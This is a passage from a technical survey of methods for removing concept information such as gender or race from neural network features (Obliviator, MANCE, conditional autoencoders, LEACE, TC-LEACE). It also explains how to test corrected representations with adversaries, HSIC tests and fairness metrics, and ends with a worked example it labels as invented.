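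Because LEOPARD uses a linear map, it can remove a nonlinear signal only by deleting every dimension involved. On the DIAL tweets, it kept only 15 dimensions and still left race recoverable with 57.2% accuracy, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM, which use nonlinear networks, did better on both measures (53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment).

The corrected features were also not independent of gender, even though gender accuracy was near chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained MLPs to predict professions from these features, then added up the differences between women's and men's shares of each predicted profession. The sum was 0.57 for the original features and 0.29 for the 50-dimensional corrected features. If the features were independent of gender, the sum would be zero, apart from sampling error. If women and men were equally common, a sum of 0.29 would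 let someone guess gender from the predicted profession alone with 57% accuracy.

### Obliviator and the nested problem

HSIC depends on functions of the corrected features, so the problem that Akbari and colleagues want to solve is nested:

min over r, max over f and g of Cov(f(r(X)), g(Z)).

For a fixed r, the best f and g have a closed form because they are the singular functions from the derivation of HSIC. But they change whenever r changes, so no single matrix calculation gives the best correction.

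Even a correction with one parameter can mislead gradient descent. Suppose r multiplies x₂ by s, and x₂ is normally distributed in both classes with variances 0.5 and 1.5. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the squared MMD is

1/√(1 + s²) + 1/√(1 + 3s²) − 2/√(1 + 2s²).

This is zero at s = 0, rises to about 0.061 near s = 1.5, and then falls towards zero as s grows. Starting from s = 2, gradient descent would keep increasing s, and the loss would approach zero even though multiplying a feature by a large number removes no information. To prevent this, Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues both rescale every output vector before computing HSIC.

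Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, divides the problem into rounds:

1. Train a small MLP encoder to minimise the HSIC between its output and the concept, minus weighted HSIC terms that reward dependence on the original features and on the current round's input. If task labels are available, another term rewards dependence on them.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and look for functions of its output that covary strongly with the same variables but have zero covariance with the concept. This is an eigenvalue problem with a direct solution.
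3. Use the values of these functions as the input to a new encoder, and repeat.

The rounds are necessary in practice. When the researchers trained a single encoder with the same loss, gender accuracy stopped falling and began to oscillate before it reached chance. A larger encoder with four hidden layers also failed to remove the gender information. MLPs could no longer predict gender from its output, but an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel still reached about 80% accuracy. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions with step 2, the MLPs did as well as the SVM, so the output had still contained the information, in a form that made the MLPs hard to train.

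They therefore judged every method by the most successful of ten adversaries, three MLPs and seven SVMs. The comparison included INLP, FaRM, KRaM and an adversarial training method. On frozen BERT features of the biographies, without using profession labels, the most successful adversary scored 8 points above chance against the best earlier method and at chance against Obliviator. On features from a BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, with profession labels available, it scored 14 points above chance against the best earlier method and again at chance against Obliviator.

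Most of the training time was spent removing the last few points of gender accuracy above chance. On frozen BERT features, lowering accuracy from 99.4% to 60% took about 160 seconds, and lowering it from there to chance took another 320. With the fine-tuned features, 97% of the training time was spent lowering accuracy from 63% to chance.

One of the paper's fairness measurements is hard to reconcile with complete removal. Averaged over the 28 professions, the difference between women's and men's shares of the predictions fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147 for BERT. Multiplying by 28 to match the scale used for LEOPARD gives a fall from 0.57 to 0.41, where independence would give zero. The paper does not specify the stage of removal for this measurement, so it may come from an earlier one. Otherwise, the profession classifier picked up a signal that all ten adversaries missed. On a set of tweets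 labelled for whether they mention another user, the average difference fell much further, from 0.219 to 0.006.

### Editing along the data

MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, edits each feature vector in small steps, using an adversary to choose the direction, and has no overall loss for the correction. Its distinguishing idea is that natural feature vectors lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the vectors have entries. If this is right, a step along the surface should damage other information less than a step away from it.

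1. Train an MLP to predict the concept, and calculate the direction in which its output changes fastest at each vector.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the original features, and the directions in which these neighbours vary most.
3. Keep only the part of the MLP's direction that lies along those of the neighbours, with more weight on directions that vary more.
4. Subtract some of the vector's component along the result. The step may be no longer than a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
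5. Repeat, and train a new MLP every eight rounds.

MANCE++, the fullest version of MANCE, first applies two closed-form corrections, LEACE for means and CovMatch for the two largest differences in variance. Unlike Obliviator, MANCE keeps the number of entries in each vector the same, so researchers can put the edited features back into a language model.

Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. The 39 text settings combine the 13 language models and three concepts from their LEACE tests. The 80 image settings cover 40 face attributes, each with two sets of other attributes to preserve. A method could lower accuracy on the information to preserve, such as profession, by no more than a fixed amount. The table shows the number of text settings, out of 39, in which each method brought a newly trained MLP's accuracy to within half a point of chance.

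| Method | Budget of 1 point | Budget of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 5 | 5 |
| INLP | 7 | 8 |
| Obliviator | 13 | 13 |
| MANCE alone | 13 | 24 |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 23 | 29 |
| LEACE and CovMatch, then MANCE (MANCE++) | 19 | 34 |
| Same preparation, steps in any direction | 7 | 11 |

Gender was the hardest concept to remove because it is closely tied to profession. With a 5-point budget, MANCE++ reduced the MLP's accuracy to chance for 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator did so for none. With a 1-point budget, MANCE++ did so for only three. On the images, even when the information to preserve was closely correlated with the target, MANCE++ stayed within a 3-point budget for 34 of 40 attributes, compared with 15 for Obliviator.

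The last row of the table supports following the surface, but it does not isolate that effect, because the variant used one step size for all vectors and so also lacked the limit in step 4. The measurements are also fairly coarse. Each text setting had 2,400 test examples, which gives a standard error of about one point, and each image setting had only 300, which gives almost three. For iterative methods, the researchers reported whichever step came closest to chance within the budget, so some of the successes could be luck. The adversary was also a small MLP, much like the ones that guided the edits. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that these results are measurements under a fixed test, not guarantees.

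### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues return to a single loss. Their encoder turns a feature vector into a code r(X) of 512 numbers, and a decoder d tries to reconstruct the original vector from the code and the concept label:

E‖X − d(r(X), Z)‖² + λ HSIC(r(X), Z).

The decoder receives the label, so the encoder does not need to store the concept for the reconstruction to succeed, and the HSIC term penalises any trace of the concept it does store. Only the encoder is needed after training, so unlike QLEACE, this method does not need labels for new inputs.

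Obliviator also rewards preserving information, but it measures this with HSIC. Simai and colleagues prove that HSIC is unsuitable for this because it has no fixed relationship to mutual information. They rescale the features, as in the example with s, which changes HSIC but not the mutual information. Two codes can therefore have equal HSIC with the original features but contain different amounts of information about them.

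The researchers compared the methods on frozen features from four language models. They trained an MLP with five hidden layers three times to predict the concept and used the highest accuracy. When gender accuracy on BERT features of the biographies was about 56%, the autoencoder, which never used profession labels, preserved a profession accuracy of about 74%, while Obliviator preserved about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them.

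| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The results are from the best of five training runs for each configuration, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use. The LLaMA figure is also for features from which gender could still be predicted 9 points more accurately than by always guessing the more common gender. Even so, the difference of 13 to 18 points with BERT is too large to dismiss as a lucky run. An SVM and a k-nearest-neighbour classifier predicted gender with 54.3% and 56.8% accuracy, not much better than the MLP.

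The choice of adversary mattered more on the tweets labelled for mentions. An MLP predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% baseline, but a k-nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%.

### What the autoencoder's theorem guarantees

Simai and colleagues call a code r(X) perfectly guarded if it is independent of the concept Z and no other function of X that is independent of Z has more mutual information with X. They prove that r(X) is perfectly guarded if it is independent of Z and the decoder reconstructs X exactly from r(X) and Z.

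The proof is short. Write H for entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. The code is a function of X, so its mutual information with X is the same as with X and Z together:

I(X; r(X)) = I(X, Z; r(X)) = I(Z; r(X)) + I(X; r(X) | Z).

Independence makes I(Z; r(X)) zero. Writing the remaining term as a difference of entropies gives

I(X; r(X)) = H(X | Z) − H(X | r(X), Z).

The last term is what remains unknown about X when the code and the concept are known. It cannot be negative, so no independent code can contain more than H(X | Z) bits of information about X. When reconstruction is exact, the term is zero and the code reaches this limit.

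The independence assumption alone guarantees protection against every classifier. The theorem adds that exact reconstruction rules out unnecessary loss of information. It applies to discrete variables and assumes that the features are a function of the concept and other content U, which is independent of the concept.

That last assumption is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the features record only gender and profession, and there are as many women as men. Of the women, 80% are nurses and 20% are surgeons, while 20% of the men are nurses and 80% are surgeons. Let the code be "typical" for female nurses and male surgeons, and "untypical" for everyone else. The code is independent of gender, because 80% of both women and men are typical. A decoder that is also given gender can reconstruct everyone's features exactly, since a typical woman must be a nurse and a typical man a surgeon.

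All the theorem's conditions hold, with typicality as the content U. But half of the typical people are nurses, and so are half of the untypical ones, so the code is useless for predicting profession. The theorem counts how many bits of X survive, and these need not be the bits that a downstream model needs. (Anyone who already knows a person's profession can also combine it with the code to infer their gender, a kind of leakage within task classes that needs a separate test.)

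Simai and colleagues examined what happens when other content does depend on the concept, using artificial data with three hidden variables. They tied only one variable to a concept with four values and varied the strength of the connection. An MLP's accuracy on the concept stayed near chance at every strength. The two unrelated variables remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code. The third became harder to recover as the connection strengthened, although most of it survived at moderate strengths. This is reassuring about training when the connection is weak, but real features may be connected to a concept in much more complicated ways than in this data.

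Independence is a property of the whole population, but training can only estimate HSIC on samples. To test for independence, the researchers computed HSIC on new tweets and compared it with its values after shuffling the concept labels 500 times. They repeated this test on 20 separate samples. If the code were independent of race, a test at the 5% level would reject independence in about one of the 20.

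| Tweets per sample | Rejections, mention dataset | Rejections, sentiment dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The original BERT features failed in all 20 samples at every size. The autoencoder had therefore reduced the dependence, with HSIC falling by a factor of at least 67 on both datasets, but had not eliminated it. A test on only 1,000 tweets would have found no evidence of the remaining dependence.

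For imperfect training, Simai and colleagues prove that if the mean squared reconstruction error is at most ε, someone with the code and the concept can recover U with an error of at most L²ε, where L measures how sensitive U is to small changes in X. Nobody knows the value of L for BERT. The theory gives no corresponding bound on how well a classifier can recover the concept when HSIC is small but not zero. The example with s shows that such a bound cannot depend on HSIC alone, since rescaling can bring HSIC close to zero without affecting any classifier that adjusts to the new scale.

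The researchers acknowledge that the theorem also does not guarantee that gradient descent will find a code that meets either condition. The theorem describes an ideal solution, and a user can only test how close a trained encoder comes to it.

### The case against a general method

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect features against every nonlinear classifier without damaging them, unless researchers know how the data arose. The conjecture rests on a suspicion that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the concept is encrypted in the features.

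Suppose a feature vector contains 256 random bits and one more bit that gives the person's gender as 0 or 1, flipped or not according to a secret function of the random bits. To anyone who doesn't know the function, the extra bit looks random and unrelated to gender. HSIC on any realistic sample would be no larger than chance, no trained adversary would succeed, and training would give a learned correction no signal to delete the bit. Someone who knows the function could still recover gender every time. Deleting all 257 bits would be safe, but a general method would then have to delete everything that looks random.

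Knowing how the data arose would solve the problem. If researchers had generated the features with a known program, they could rerun it with a random gender input, which would remove the link between gender and the features without requiring them to decode gender.

The encryption argument is strong against a guarantee of full independence but much weaker against a practical one. A company that worries about classifiers trained on its published features does not need to remove information that nobody can decode, and these experiments provide no evidence that BERT or similar models encrypt anything. Obliviator, MANCE and the autoencoder all show that, for ordinary encoders, researchers can bring strong nonlinear classifiers close to chance while preserving much of the task performance. This counters the pessimistic reading of the conjecture, that any such attempt would ruin the features. It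 does not refute the conjecture itself, which is about all possible data. Neither does the autoencoder's theorem, which states what a perfect solution would achieve but not how to find one. Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear removal as an open problem.

Information theory sets separate limits that more computation cannot overcome. The features X have H(X) bits of entropy, and the best code independent of the concept Z keeps H(X | Z) of them. The minimum loss is therefore I(X; Z), which is at most one bit for a concept with two values. This loss is small, but the lost information may be relevant to the task.

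For any code that is independent of Z, the same steps as in the autoencoder's proof show that I(Y; r(X)) cannot exceed H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about the task label once the concept is known. With the nurses and surgeons above, profession has 1 bit of entropy, but only 0.72 bits remain once gender is known. Accuracy is also limited, because predictions from an independent code must label the same share of women and men as nurses. Whatever that share is, the error rates for women and men add up to at least 60 percentage points, an average of at least 30%. A classifier that uses the code therefore cannot be more than 70% accurate, even if the original features identified every profession perfectly.

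Akbari and colleagues used tweets labelled for race and sentiment to measure how a correlation like this affects removal. When race and sentiment were unrelated, lowering race accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute the larger loss to biased estimates of HSIC. If the test tweets had the same imbalance, the 70% limit would also explain part of the loss, but not a fall to 57.8%.

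The limit on accuracy is probably less restrictive for the biographies. The sum of differences of 0.57 in an ordinary classifier's predictions suggests how much the professions of women and men differ. If the true professions differ by the same amount, the limit is about 87%, well above both the 80% that an MLP achieves on the original BERT features and the 74% that remained after the autoencoder. Much of the accuracy lost so far may therefore be avoidable. With features from DeepSeek and access to profession labels, Obliviator lost only a little profession accuracy while reducing gender prediction to chance, and Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss from removal depends largely on how gender and profession are entangled in a given model.

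## How to test a corrected representation

LEACE makes the class means equal only on the data that researchers fit it to, and training a learned correction may not achieve even the condition in its loss. Anyone who wants to rely on corrected features therefore has to test them on new data. No single measurement is enough, so the test has several steps:

1. Fit the correction on one part of the data, train adversaries on another part, and evaluate them on a third. Without this separation, a linear adversary can score at chance simply because of how LEACE works.
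2. Train new adversaries on the corrected features, from a linear classifier up to large nonlinear ones, and report the most successful. A weak adversary can miss information that a better one would find.
3. Test for independence with HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence. This can reveal a remaining signal that the adversaries failed to learn.
4. Run the downstream model and compare its predictions for each group. Low leakage does not ensure that the model treats the groups alike or still performs its task.
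5. If the concept is associated with the task label, repeat the tests among examples with the same task label. Measurements over the whole dataset can hide leakage within these groups.

### Separate data

He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people's faces, labelled for 40 attributes such as smiling. In each of five training sets, they used 80% of the people to fit LEACE and the other 20% to train adversaries, then tested the adversaries on new people. They kept all photographs of a person in the same part of the data, so an adversary could not succeed by recognising someone from its training set.

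The reported metric is the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random example with the attribute than to a random example without it. A tie counts as half. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that separate the two groups perfectly have an AUROC of 1.

When He and colleagues trained and evaluated a linear probe on LEACE's own fitting data, its AUROC was exactly 0.5 for every attribute and encoder. This result was guaranteed because LEACE equalizes the class means on that data, and the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy then gives every image the same score, making every comparison a tie. On new people, the average AUROC was about 0.54 to 0.55 for linear adversaries, depending on the encoder, and 0.86 to 0.90 for MLPs.

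Linear adversaries can beat chance on new data because the class means that LEACE uses are only estimates. For normally distributed classes, He and colleagues give a rough upper limit on the AUROC that this error allows:

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)))),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of examples used to fit LEACE, p is the share of them with the concept, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 features and two equally common classes, the limit is 0.65 for 10,000 examples and 0.55 for 100,000. A linear adversary that reaches 0.55 on new data may therefore be a reason to fit LEACE on more data, not to abandon it.

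### Adversaries of increasing strength

Bolukbasi and colleagues set the gender component of neutral words to zero, so their correction was certain to pass a test that measured only this component. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, instead tested how the corrected vectors cluster. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without labels, to divide these words' corrected vectors into two clusters.

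The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. The match was 85.6% for a second method, which trains an embedding to concentrate gender in one entry that users can discard. "Nurse" no longer had a component along the gender direction, but was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also trained an SVM with a Gaussian kernel on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted their original bias with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

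Linear leakage is enough to explain the clustering result. With two clusters, k-means assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat, and a linear classifier with the same boundary would have done equally well. Removing one hand-picked direction therefore left much of the gender information accessible even to linear models, at least for the most biased words.

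A linear probe can expose a failure like this, but passing one is much weaker evidence that a correction worked. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used logistic regression to test two corrections of CLIP features for photographs of faces. The first, SFID, finds the 100 of 512 entries that are most useful for predicting an attribute and replaces them with neutral values. The second, their own method SPD, uses INLP to find directions, removes them, and then adds back a neutral average along them.

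| Attribute | Equal guessing | Original | SFID | SPD, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.0% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 59.3% |
| Race (7 groups) | 14.3% | 71.4% | 70.9% | 19.1% |
| Age (9 groups) | 11.1% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 29.6% |

SFID clearly fails, since it reduced even a linear probe's accuracy by less than one point. SPD does much better, but these results do not show that it protects against an MLP. Avitan and colleagues found that MLPs could often recover gender after INLP, which SPD uses to find its directions.

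Zhao and colleagues also probed for attributes they had not tried to remove. Deleting ten directions for age lowered accuracy on gender to 55.5%, further than deleting ten directions for gender did. Testing only for age would have missed this damage, which matters to someone who needs to keep the other attributes.

Simai and colleagues note that much earlier work used an MLP with a single hidden layer of 100 units as the nonlinear adversary. They warn that such a weak probe underestimates leakage and makes a correction look better than it is. Their k-nearest-neighbour classifier beat their much deeper MLP on one of the tweet datasets, so a set of adversaries should also include different kinds of classifier.

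Choosing the highest of many scores on the test data overstates leakage slightly, because the top adversary may have scored well partly by chance. It is better to choose the adversary on validation data and evaluate it once on the test data. When researchers compare corrections, they should give each one the same number of adversaries and training runs.

### An independence test

Adversaries can miss information that is still in the features, or overfit to noise. HSIC does not require training a classifier, so Simai and colleagues used it as a separate check on their autoencoder. They compared HSIC for the real concept labels with its values after shuffling the labels. This test must use data that was not used to fit the correction or choose its settings. The p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of shuffles and k is the number of shuffles in which HSIC is at least as high as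 with the real labels. With 500 shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.002.

A low p-value is evidence of dependence, but a high one may only mean that the sample was too small to detect it. The autoencoder passed every test with 1,000 tweets but often failed with 5,000. Every reported result should therefore include the sample size, as well as the kernel and its width.

The p-value also does not measure how easily someone could recover the concept. With enough data, even a dependence too weak for any adversary to use can produce a low p-value. The adversaries' scores are needed to judge how strong the dependence is.

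### Leakage and biased predictions

Leakage measures what someone could infer from the features, but the downstream model may not use that information. Ravfogel and colleagues cite seven studies from 2021 to 2023 that found a weak or inconsistent relationship between bias measured in a model's representations and bias in its predictions.

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compares intrinsic and extrinsic fairness metrics across 19 language models. It finds that the two do not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for noisy data and differences in experimental set-up. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) uses a thought experiment to show that associations between groups and value-laden words can be unrelated to how well a model performs for each group.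 It also finds no correlation between the two in practice.

These studies include measures of association other than an adversary's accuracy. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022) is more directly relevant because it examines methods that remove sensitive information from representations. Across a diverse set of these methods, fairer representations did not imply fairer performance.

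However, *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022) reports that, for all the models it tested on tabular data, discrimination was higher when the sensitive attribute could be predicted more accurately. The relationship probably depends on the task. If gender helps to predict the label in the training data, training can lead a classifier to use whatever gender information remains. Otherwise, the classifier may not use it.

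The result also depends on the definition of fairness. If features are completely independent of gender, a classifier that uses only those features will give each label to the same share of women and men, apart from sampling error. But it can still correctly label nurses of one gender much more often than nurses of the other.

Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. A classifier labels half of each group as nurses. Among the women, it labels 62.5% of the nurses correctly and mislabels no surgeons. Among the men, it labels every nurse correctly but mislabels 37.5% of the surgeons. The predicted labels are independent of gender, so they leak nothing about it, but the true positive rate for nurses is 37.5 percentage points lower for women. The test should therefore report both the share of each group that receives each label and the true positive rates.

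The test should also report task accuracy, since a classifier that gives everyone the same label has no gaps between groups. On the tweets labelled for sentiment, Simai and colleagues compared methods at a similar level of fairness, where the rates at which the racial groups received each label differed by about 0.03 on average. Sentiment accuracy was about 69% with their autoencoder, compared with about 67% for Obliviator with sentiment labels and about 60% without them.

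*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of downstream model can reverse the conclusion. Mertia and colleagues used UrbanCars, a vehicle classification dataset in which the background and a second object are both misleading clues. PRISM and its simpler variant, PRISM-mini, correct CLIP features using text descriptions of such clues. A language model proposes the descriptions, but Mertia and colleagues also tried correct descriptions written by experts.

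Two classifiers used the corrected features. The first had no trained weights and chose the class whose text description had the highest cosine similarity to the image. The second was a linear head trained on these features. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group of images it classified least accurately, with groups defined by both clues.

| Correction | Cosine similarity | Trained linear head |
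|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| PRISM | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, correct descriptions | 30.7% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini, correct descriptions | 9.7% | 21.0% |

Every correction improved results with cosine similarity but worsened them with a trained linear head. The linear head's overall accuracy also fell, from 81.2% to between 61.5% and 76.6%, so this was not a trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment of the groups. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the directions for the two clues overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. Removing several directions may also delete information about the vehicle itself. A test that used only cosine similarity would mislead someone who plans to train a linear head.

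### A concept associated with the task

If most nurses are women, knowing that someone is a nurse lets you make a good guess about their gender. The features leak more information about gender if they help distinguish women from men among nurses, or among surgeons.

The chest-tube example illustrated why a correction cannot make the concept's means equal both overall and within task classes without losing the linear task signal. The proof by He and colleagues is short. Let Y be 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men. The difference between the shares of women and men who are nurses is

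β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0).

Suppose the mean of the corrected features is m₁ for nurses and m₀ for surgeons, whatever their gender. Then

E[r(X) | Z = z] = m₀ + P(Y = 1 | Z = z)(m₁ − m₀),

E[r(X) | Z = 1] − E[r(X) | Z = 0] = β(m₁ − m₀).

The overall means are equal only if β = 0 or m₁ = m₀. In the first case, gender and profession are not associated. In the second, the professions have the same mean, so no linear predictor of profession can beat a constant under any convex loss.

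A nonlinear correction cannot avoid the conflict, because the two equations also hold for any function of the corrected features. So if β is not zero and the features are independent of gender both overall and within each profession, they must also be independent of profession.

If β is zero, both conditions can hold, but meeting one does not ensure the other. Suppose Y and Z are independent coin flips, and the corrected feature is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The feature is independent of Z, but the feature and Y together determine Z.

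### Measuring what the features add

He and colleagues separate these two sources of information by calculating how well the task label alone predicts the concept. The label's AUROC, which they call the imputation ceiling, is ½ + |β|/2.

For example, suppose 80% of women and 30% of men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. For a random woman and a random man, the probability that she is a nurse and he is a surgeon is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The probability that they have the same profession is 0.38, and this counts half because it is a tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75, and the formula gives the same result with β = 0.5.

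If the features contain no information about gender beyond what profession provides, no adversary can achieve an AUROC above 0.75, so a higher score is evidence of additional leakage unless sampling error explains it. Additional leakage is still possible when the score is below 0.75, because a correction can make the professions harder to distinguish while leaving gender detectable within each profession.

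The conditional AUROC measures this leakage by comparing only people with the same task label. He and colleagues give the adversary the task label as an extra input, calculate its AUROC within each task class, and average the results. They weight each class by its number of pairs with different values of the concept, such as one woman and one man. An adversary that uses only the profession gets an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives everyone in a class the same score. Reporting each class's AUROC also helps, because an average can hide strong leakage in one class.

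The conflict also makes it possible to estimate how much LEACE will harm a linear task classifier. In the example, more of the women are nurses, so women and men can have the same average score only if women score lower than men in the same profession. Suppose that within each gender, the classifier ranks a random nurse above a random surgeon 90% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, and the professions' average scores are equally far apart for women and men, then after LEACE

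- a female nurse scores higher than a male surgeon with probability Φ((1 − β)t), or 74%;
- a male nurse scores higher than a female surgeon with probability Φ((1 + β)t), or 97%.

Here t is 1.28, the value for which Φ(t) is 0.90. This calculation assumes LEACE does not change the rankings within each gender. On CelebA, He and colleagues used it to predict the loss on pairs of images that differ in the hidden attribute, with an average error of about 0.003.

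### Task-conditional LEACE

TC-LEACE makes the means equal only within each task class, so the difference β(m₁ − m₀) can remain. He et al. tested it on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to hide. The most strongly associated pair had smiling as the task and high cheekbones as the concept, with β = 0.68. About two thirds of the pairs had a β between −0.11 and 0.11.

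After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the encoder. To estimate how high it could get by chance, He and colleagues shuffled the concept labels within task classes in the adversaries' training data. Only 2.5% of these runs scored above 0.523. LEACE left 92% to 97% of the adversaries' original advantage over 0.5, and the AUROC after TC-LEACE was only 0.004 to 0.009 lower than after LEACE.

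TC-LEACE was more useful for preserving the task. For the most strongly associated third of the 85 pairs, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused for linear classifiers on image pairs that differ in the hidden attribute. It made little difference for the other pairs, and the average improvement over all 85 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The benefit was larger on the chest radiographs, which comprise 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand. With β at about 0.77, a diagnosis of collapsed lung alone predicts a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The table shows the AUROCs for features from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs.

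| Measurement | Original features | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, adversary without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional on the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, conditional, linear adversary | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, two common checks would have found no problem. A linear probe scored 0.5 on the fitting data, and the adversary that was not given the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the ceiling. But the conditional AUROC was 0.771, far above the 0.578 that chance could explain. The adversary without the diagnosis missed this because only about a fifth of the pairs its score compares share a diagnosis. That score would also have made TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, although the two leak about equally within diagnoses.

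LEACE also made the linear probe much worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients who had a tube. Before correction, the probe ranked an image with both a collapsed lung and a tube above an image with neither 95% of the time. This fell to 61% after LEACE and to 89% after TC-LEACE. An MLP lost little accuracy with either correction, and nonlinear adversaries could still detect the tube after both.

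Sampling error probably explains the linear adversary's score of 0.624 after TC-LEACE, which seems to contradict the method's guarantee. The fitting data included only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. In a further analysis, He and colleagues fitted the corrections on data that included the test images but not the adversaries' training data. The linear adversary then scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. An MLP still had a conditional AUROC of 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

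There were also too few validation images to choose the adversary by its performance within diagnoses, so the automatic procedure sometimes selected the weaker one. With features from another encoder, BiomedCLIP, choosing automatically between logistic regression and an MLP gave a conditional AUROC of 0.648 after LEACE, while the MLP alone reached 0.731.

Some corrections increase leakage within task classes. He et al. tested a method that regresses medical image features on the chest-tube label and subtracts the predicted part, which is essentially what oracle LEACE does. The method raised an MLP's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP. Much of the difference between images with and without a tube is due to the diagnosis, so subtracting the whole difference shifts images with a tube away from images without one that have the same diagnosis.

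### An invented test report

The numbers in this example are invented. An agency has BERT features for 100,000 biographies of nurses and surgeons, half of them about women. As before, 80% of the women and 30% of the men are nurses. The agency fits LEACE and then a linear profession classifier on 60,000 biographies, trains adversaries on 20,000, and tests everything on the remaining 20,000.

| Measurement | Result | What the agency can conclude |
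|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for gender, fitting data | AUROC 0.500 | The LEACE calculation worked. This is no evidence about new biographies. |
| Linear probe for gender, test data | AUROC 0.53 | This linear adversary can recover little about gender. Sampling error could explain the remaining signal, since the rough limit is 0.56. |
| Best of ten nonlinear adversaries | AUROC 0.72 | Others could infer gender from the features. The result is below the ceiling of 0.75, so it leaves open whether they add anything to profession. |
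| Nonlinear adversary given the profession | AUROC 0.70 among nurses, 0.58 among surgeons; conditional AUROC 0.66 | The features reveal gender beyond what profession reveals, since runs with shuffled labels rarely exceed 0.52. |
| HSIC test on 5,000 biographies, 500 shuffles | p = 0.002 | The features are not independent of gender. |
| Share labelled as nurses | 58% of women, 50% of men (79% and 31% before LEACE) | The predicted professions now reveal much less about gender. |
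| Nurses recognised | 70% of women, 92% of men (95% and 88% before) | The true positive rate gap has grown from 7 to 22 points and now favours men. |
| Profession accuracy | 75% (93% before) | The correction has made the classifier much less accurate. |

The agency could use this classifier if it wanted to label similar shares of women and men as nurses and could accept the loss of accuracy. It should not use the classifier to find qualified nurses, because it would miss 30% of the women and 8% of the men. It also should not publish the features as free of gender information. TC-LEACE might restore some of the accuracy, but the agency would still need a nonlinear correction or restricted access to protect the features from nonlinear adversaries.
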